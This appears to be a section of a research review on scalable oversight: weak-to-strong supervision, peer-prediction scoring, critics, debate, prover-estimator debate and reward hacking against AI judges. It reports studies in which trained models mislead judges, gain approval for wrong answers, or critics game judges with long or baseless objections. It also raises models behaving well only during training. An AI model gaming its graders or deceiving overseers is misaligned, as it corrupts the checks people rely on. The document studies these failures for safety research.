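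Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because each supervisor in a chain learns from the one before. If the first judge approves a certain kind of wrong answer, the second may learn to approve it too, and so may later judges. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between the steps could make errors grow or shrink. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a strong model could inherit a weak one's bad aims, though the paper did not test this. However, Burns and colleagues' students avoided some of their supervisors' errors. A chain could therefore correct random mistakes while preserving systematic ones, as in the example of the sarcastic reviews.

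### Does a capable judge report what it knows?

Even a judge that recognises a wrong answer may approve it. Burns and colleagues call a model honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if what it reports is true. A more capable judge has more true beliefs but is not necessarily honest.

Training on human labels can discourage honesty. A judge that reports its own view of each answer earns the same reward as one that predicts the human supervisor's verdict, except on questions the human gets wrong, where only the second judge is rewarded. Researchers call the second judge a "human simulator", and they call the wider problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge".

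Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make both problems look too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting people, whereas today's large models may be poor at predicting a particular small model's errors. Today's models have also been trained on many correct answers written by people, and knowledge that goes beyond what people have written may be harder to draw out.

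Milder failures already occur. The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment sometimes went along with participants' misunderstandings. Sun and colleagues' judges chose wrong answers to problems they could solve themselves. This need not be dishonest, but it affects the grade in the same way dishonesty would.

In the most serious case, a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is in training. Cotra concedes that sandwiching does not address this directly. She expects weaker versions of the problem to appear first in models that cannot yet cause a catastrophe, which would give researchers time to study them.

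### Scoring answers without an answer key

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, try to reward honesty without correct labels. They use peer prediction, a method from economics that scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other people's answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which can be very small, estimates the probability of one answer before and after reading another. The score is

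ln(probability after) − ln(probability before).

Suppose the small model gives Ben's answer a probability of 20% before reading Anna's answer and 50% after. Anna's score is ln(0.5 / 0.2), or 0.92. If her answer had misled the small model and lowered the probability to 10%, she would have scored −0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who doesn't understand it can't predict the answers of those who do.

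Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same background beliefs, none gains by lying while the others are honest. A second proof covers models with different beliefs, if the group is large and varied. Neither proof rules out models gaining by lying together.

The researchers also tested the method in training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model computing the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. Rewards from an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters were less effective. Only one of the four models supplying answers had instructions to deceive, so most answers were honest.

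In another experiment, they measured the correlation between scores and whether answers were correct, with scoring models of different sizes:

| Parameters of the scoring model | 0.135 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Ordinary AI judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with small scoring models, and ordinary judging did better with large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from reading another model's answer if it can work out the answer itself. The largest ordinary judge still had the best result in the table, so peer prediction looks most useful when no judge is nearly as capable as the models it grades.

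It can also reward the wrong answers. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored answers from four models, lies scored higher than honest answers once two or more of the four were lying. A much smaller scoring model was less prone to this. The same problem could arise if all the models honestly made the same mistake, because that mistake would also help predict the others' answers.

When the researchers averaged scores within each field, the correlation with accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

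## Can critics and debate help a weaker judge grade a stronger model?

A critic can help a weaker judge by naming a specific fault, so the judge can check one claim instead of a whole answer. In tests on programming and logic puzzles, critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims. Debate between two models has helped most when the judge could not see the evidence, and much less when it could. Both methods can fail when an argument is long and neither side can find its flaw.

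### One fault instead of sixty

The travel plan in the first section lists sixty train times, one of them for a train that doesn't run on Sundays. A judge that checks ten of the sixty at random misses the error five times in six. If a critic says that the train on day nine doesn't run on Sundays, the judge can look up that one train in the timetable and reject the plan without having to trust the critic.

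Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write such objections. They mainly tested this on summaries of one aspect of a text. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. People who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Readers with critiques also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

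Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising their own work. But models could sometimes recognise that an answer was flawed without naming the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between recognising and naming flaws closed as models grew. A critic's failure to name a flaw is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

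Critics help people find bugs, but they can also report problems that don't exist. Elasky and colleagues cite 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues, who applied critiques to model-written code, as evidence for both.

In a hypothetical example, a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones. A judge that believes every objection accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, for an AUC of ½(1 + 0.70 − 0.20) = 0.75. If the judge instead checks each objection, upholding 90% of the valid ones and dismissing 80% of the invalid ones, it accepts 94% of correct answers and 28% of wrong ones, and its AUC rises to 0.83.

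### How debate and consultancy work

A critic only has to find fault, whereas each model in a debate also has an answer to defend. The usual procedure is:

1. Researchers give two models opposing answers to the same question and tell each to defend its own, whether or not it believes it.
2. Both models write an opening argument at the same time.
3. In later rounds, each reads the earlier arguments and replies.
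4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer.

In consultancy, a single model defends one answer and the judge can question the model. Researchers usually run each question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once the wrong one. A judge that always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. Zhang and colleagues compare the judge to a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, though an ordinary chatbot chooses its own answer and is usually right more than half the time.

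Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this in conversations between a person and one model. When people were unsure of the answer, the model persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as truths. It had relatively less success with falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth. The experiment shows that a judge can't count on a false argument sounding weak, but it doesn't show how well debate would have worked, because no opponent took part.

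### When the judge cannot see the source

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. They took the hardest questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. These are the percentages of questions that judges answered correctly:

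| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Person | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The arguments had the same total length in both procedures, so debate's advantage did not come from giving the judge more to read. A consultant can leave out the passage that contradicts its answer, but in a debate the opponent has a strong incentive to quote it.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and using another model to pick the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Rewarding a lone model for convincing the judge may therefore make the judge's verdicts worse.

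But much of debate's advantage here may have come from the quotations. An AI judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story, compared with 76% through debate.

### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested for the same effect on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying ability judged. When only the debaters could see an article, judges again did better with debate than without help, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest. Every judge, including Gemma, did best when it could read the article.

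On text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, debate still beat consultancy but was little better than having the judge answer alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Using three rounds of argument instead of one did not help.

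The comparison may understate how well debate works, because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge arguments. But developers also train models to be honest, which could weaken the debater arguing for the false answer and make debate look better than it would with a skilled liar.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so they examined "open" versions, in which the model defends the answer it prefers. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent defends the other answer, judges agreed with the model somewhat less often when it was right but caught many more of its errors.

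Overall accuracy can hide this benefit. Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 questions, roughly the rate on the text questions with nothing hidden, and the judge's behaviour is as follows (the percentages are invented):

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Judge's accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77.2% | 0.50 |
| Open debate | 80% | 50% | 75.2% | 0.65 |

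The judge in open consultancy is more accurate only because the model is usually right. Its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, so they would be useless as a reward.

### Critics that are free to agree

Elasky and colleagues went further by letting both debaters choose their own positions. The proposer writes an answer and defends it. The critic, the same model in a separate role, reads the answer and decides whether to agree. Each then makes two speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In open consultancy, the comparison case, the judge reads only the proposer's answer and defence.

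They used the 976 programming problems described earlier and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule behind some example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1. It also shows how often, among the judge's correct verdicts, it had checked the answer for itself:

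| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

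The gains in the last two rows are within the noise. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this the safer estimate. In the three successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed.

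Two conditions separated the pairs that improved from those that did not. First, the critic had to classify answers better than the judge did alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the Qwen3.5-35B critic was only 0.7 points better. In all five pairs, a model could check answers better than it could produce them, so that ability alone was not enough.

The second condition was that the judge test the critic's claims. For example, if a critic said that a program fails on an empty list, a good judge would trace the program on that input. The gpt-oss judge usually just summarised what the two sides had said. It checked far less when a critic was present, but its score barely changed, perhaps because the critic's opinion was about as reliable as its own.

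In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge had gained most of the critic's ability. This helps explain why using a larger model as the judge added almost nothing once the judge had a critique. It also means that the judge tends to miss the errors the critic misses. Critics that made mistakes mostly approved wrong answers, and a critic built from the same model as the proposer is likely to make some of the same errors.

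Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read the full debate. Extra computing power alone does not explain the benefit, at least in programming, where adding a second independent consultant helped less than adding a critic. A developer can therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals, though rebuttals might still be useful in training.

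Elasky and colleagues treat their two conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the results can't show whether either condition would be enough by itself. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models. But before relying on a critic, a developer can test both conditions with little effort by comparing the critic and judge on a few hundred labelled answers and reading some of the judge's reasoning.

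### Letting the models settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that a weak judge should not have to choose between two sophisticated arguments. They had two models answer graduate-level questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one was right. The models then look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, instead of defending their answers to the end. After each exchange, either may switch to the other's answer. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads it.

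These are the percentages of questions that two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered correctly on average:

| Consultants | Judge alone | Two separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better consultant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
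| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two proposed answers at random. Disagreement resolution did better, but for the first pair it was worse than showing the judge two separate explanations. Always believing the better of the two consultants would have beaten disagreement resolution on average, although a weak judge may not know which consultant is better.

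The benefit also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, disagreement resolution did 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself.

The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both models settled on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never corrected it. The method moves the decision from the weak judge to the strong models and assumes they honestly try to find the truth, so it is useful only if they are already trustworthy.

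### Judges who know what the model thinks

A judge who hears the model's answer first may then look for reasons to believe it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in people in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. The model was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

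In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with the model. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those participants were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found the same advantage for AI judges in open debate.

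The second study showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and gave them about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Ten people who used the web but never saw GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any of the supporting claims may have made people more confident in the conclusion. A wrong answer about a contract, for example, may contain mostly accurate legal definitions. A bonus of $15 per correct answer did not remove the effect.

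Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On the exam questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded partly by answering themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. That strategy helps only when people know things the model doesn't, so it helps less as models improve.

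### False arguments too long to search

For large problems, researchers have proposed a recursive form of debate. One model splits its claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step that relies on a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

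A critic helps a weaker judge only if it can find the faulty step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where it was. Both sides might know that the conclusion was false but be unable to say which step was wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

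Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is easy to prove composite (a product of smaller numbers) but extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, then splits this into two claims: it has none below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't easily tell which, because knowing would help to factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and almost every piece the judge examines will contain no factor.

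The judge can't side with a debater just for saying there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Random checks don't help much either, because they would usually miss a single flawed step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments short enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few errors.

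### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

In prover–estimator debate, the honest opponent no longer has to say where the flaw in a claim is. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses if she is wrong. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judge decides whether the remaining small claim is true.

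Suppose Alice's claim is false because one of its ten subclaims is false, but neither side can tell which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess, with a 10% chance of being right. Here he can instead say that exactly one subclaim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gains low without using much more computing power than she does.

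But Bob can use the same estimates against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, each 90% is off by only 10 percentage points, yet together the estimates wrongly imply that the main claim is false. Honest provers therefore need arguments that hold even when each subclaim is slightly in doubt.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ (unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter). If each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of changing must be at most ρ × ε. For an argument with ten steps, all necessary, ρ is 10. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4.

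The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so an honest Alice can recover any earlier losses once Bob, or finally the judge, tells the truth. But her guaranteed average reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1) when the argument splits d times. With three splits, this is 1/256 for the drug example's ρ of 4 and 1/10,000 for a ρ of 10, while the reward in the final round can be as high as 1. Fragile arguments thus leave little incentive for honesty, and the procedure may reject a true answer if no sturdier argument supports it.

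The proof that honesty is the better strategy also requires Alice to know whether each subclaim she uses is true, Bob to have access to much the same knowledge, and the human judge to be right about the small claims at the end. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving said that the result would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability.

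Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often real questions have stable arguments. They can construct a stable argument when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but someone must then establish that the evidence is independent. In the same discussion, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol does not solve the examples she first used to describe the problem.

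## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that it can mislead?

A model that learns from a judge's grades produces more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers that the judge accepts by mistake. This often leads to reward hacking, where the model earns more reward without doing the task better. Better judges tend to delay or limit the damage, but in several experiments they did not prevent it. In one large test on mathematics problems, training a critic alongside the model kept accuracy from falling, but only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques.

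### How a rare mistake becomes common

A judge's rare mistakes stay rare when it grades a fixed set of answers, but in training the answers change in response to the grades. Suppose a model attempts a hard question 1,000 times and only one attempt is correct. The judge accepts that attempt, along with 10 others whose errors it overlooks, and rejects the remaining 989, so it has accepted only 1% of the wrong answers.

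Now suppose each round of training doubles the frequency of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 correct answers and 10,240 wrongly accepted ones for every 989 that the judge rejects. The judge now approves 92% of the model's answers, though only 8% are correct. The judge has not changed, but its false acceptance rate has risen from 1% to 91%.

Random mistakes do not grow like this, because the model cannot learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of grading errors in training, explains their effect. Common training methods compare an answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question, so only the difference between correct and wrong answers matters. With random errors, that difference shrinks by a factor of

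J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is 0.7. Correct answers still earn more reward on average, but the gap is smaller than it would be with a judge that made no errors.

Training can tolerate a good deal of this noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best average score on automatic tests was 0.892 with random error rates of 5% in both directions, and 0.869 with rates of 30%. At 50%, where J is 0 and the reward contains no information, the best score was still 0.781. Much of the score therefore probably reflects what the model could do before this training.

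However, AI judges tend to repeat the same mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared these systematic errors with random ones by adding each kind to a perfect checker of sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors only delayed learning. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format.

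When the checker systematically accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy rose and then levelled off too low. By about the 50th update to the model, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every attempt then earned full reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With one word, accuracy again levelled off. With another, it fell almost to zero because the model began writing answers that used the word but ended in a made-up number. The initial false acceptance rate did not predict the outcome. Accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low, and one pattern of errors caused a collapse while a similar pattern with a higher error rate only made accuracy level off.

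### Reward models and human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before AI judges became common. They used reward models, which the first section calls preference models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones trained on its choices supplied the reward. As training continued, the scores the large model gave first rose and then fell. Using larger models to supply the reward gave better results, while the size of the model being trained made little difference to how much it over-optimised.

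When the reward model was used only to pick the best of several answers, without any training, the true score followed the curve d(α − βd). Here d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the answering model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave participants three minutes to check an answer about a long story. After the model was trained with RLHF, participants accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%, although it was hardly more accurate. When participants had ten minutes to check a program, the false acceptance rate rose by 18.3 percentage points after RLHF.

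The reading result is weaker than it looks. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the ICLR conference's blog, reports that the reward model never had access to the story, and that the model in training was given so little of it that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score arguments on how convincing they sounded.

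Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text of the story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They retested only one of the two reading set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They did not rerun the programming experiment, which had also truncated about a third of its problem descriptions.

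### Do better judges prevent reward hacking?

A judge's accuracy on existing answers is a poor guide to its reliability in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that models used to check mathematics were more accurate than hand-written rules on a fixed set of answers, but more vulnerable to reward hacking.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges of different sizes to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then used each judge to train models on everyday requests, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the trained models earned almost the highest possible reward from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b reached a higher peak and fell later, but they still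 fell.

Judges that reasoned first did not solve the problem, although the models they trained also scored well with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, and found that it was consistently misleading the judge. The same model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test graded by GPT-4.1, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. An independent judge can therefore give a model high scores even when its answers have not improved.

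Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far such mistakes carry over to other judges. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, graded its own answers and learned from the grades. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. These are the percentages of its wrong answers that different judges accepted:

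| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44 | 55 |

Using that panel of three judges as the reward did not help. The model learned to satisfy all three, and the share of its wrong answers that a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel accepted rose from 56% to 85%.

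Zhou had deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it was right 84% of the time, and the judge's approval rate was only about 9 points higher than the model's accuracy. This gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so this kind of inflation is most dangerous on tasks that the model usually fails.

### Judge quality or distance from the model?

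Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Engels and colleagues' estimates for chains of supervisors also depend on the difference in ability. The judge's own quality may instead determine the damage, regardless of that difference.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested both explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against different judges. The task was school mathematics. The judges saw no reference answer and replied yes or no without writing out any reasoning. The table shows results for the smaller model with five of the judges, before training and after 150 steps:

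| Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Answers accepted (%) | Answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 |

Even the best of these judges missed simple errors. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

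As a control, Wang trained both models with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it failed to improve under the judges because of their grades. The smaller model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, which is within the noise. It might not have improved in 150 steps with any reward, but that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell under most of the judges.

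To compare the two explanations, Wang measured damage as the rise in the judge's false acceptance rate divided by the largest possible rise. With the smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter judge's rate rose from 27% to 86%, or 59 of a possible 73 points, for a damage score of about 0.8. Across the 12 combinations of model and judge, damage tended to be smaller when the judge started with a higher AUC (a rank correlation of −0.69).

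Wang also compared two pairs chosen in advance. The damage reached 0.5 after about 26 steps when the smaller model was trained against the 3-billion-parameter judge, and after 90 steps when the larger model was trained against the 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of its model, so if the size of that lead determined how quickly damage occurred, the first pair should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5. A second planned comparison gave a similar result.

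Twelve combinations of small models, with only two to four runs each, cannot settle the question. Wang calculates the distance using the judge's AUC and the model's starting accuracy, and within each trained model's results, judges with a higher AUC also rank higher on distance. With only two trained models, the statistics could not separate AUC from distance.

The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the models they supervise. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it solved the problems about as well as the model did (58.5% against 61%). It also came from a different model family, which matters because the damage varied widely between families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

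### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that when the judge can solve the problem, requiring it to write down its own answer before making any comparison prevents most of these errors. The judge accepted only 1.2% of the trained model's wrong answers under this rule, even though it could still see the answer under review. When it was just told to recompute the answer, it accepted 71.9%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, but had been relying on the answer it was shown.

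In a further test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the model was rewarded for matching the judge's answer. Like the private solver described earlier, this judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three training runs.

The new reward prevented false progress, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Even directly rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only 3 points in this set-up. The remedy also needs a final answer that the judge can compare with its own, and a judge that can find the correct answer itself. In a programming test, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters became less reliable when it answered first, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

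### Training a critic alongside the model

A judge weaker than the model often cannot solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model under strong training pressure will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless developers add something to the process. They tested whether adding a critic would prevent this.

In the main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

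The same model played both roles, writing solutions in some attempts and criticising them in others. The judge read the solution and the critique before casting the eight votes described in the first section. The solver earned the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earned the rest. In a comparison run, the correct answers served as the reward instead:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
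|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts became steadily less informative, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

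The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The size of the gap also depends on a single run with the correct answers.

### Why stability matters more than the peak

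To stop training at peak accuracy, a developer needs the correct answers to measure accuracy against. Without them, the developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising after the peak when the judge is used alone. The version with the highest reward could therefore be one of the least accurate. With the critic, training for too long lowers accuracy much less, so the steadier accuracy matters more in practice than the 2 extra points.

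The critic slowed training because Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable, and because only about half of each batch of attempts trained the model to solve problems.

They also tried ways of helping the judge that needed fewer resources. Having the judge choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking. When the model had to present its solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and later fell further than with ordinary solutions.

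The critic mattered more when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, reward hacking began sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critique then raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic, although the solver's reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

Kenton and colleagues also noticed that gains in reward carried over to new problems more fully when the reward came from the judge than from the correct answers. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Learning to mislead the judge on a few questions could therefore change how the model answers many others.

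### Why the critiques needed a word limit

The critic can mislead the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, the judge favoured long critiques. Critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every time and accuracy collapsed. The critic also had the advantage of reading the solution before writing its critique, whereas the solver had to prepare for any possible objection.

The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for longer critiques. Results were similar at all three lengths. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

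Even with the limit, the critic often raised trivial or unfounded objections. It had instructions to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this behaviour because they discard the critiques after training and keep only the model's ability to write solutions. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as forcefully as possible. They still worry that the tactics they saw, and the limits needed to contain them, could keep the judge from seeing real errors.

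In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic improved only slowly. Another critic, rewarded only for classifying solutions correctly, learned to do so reasonably well. Persuading the judge therefore seems harder than recognising the errors.

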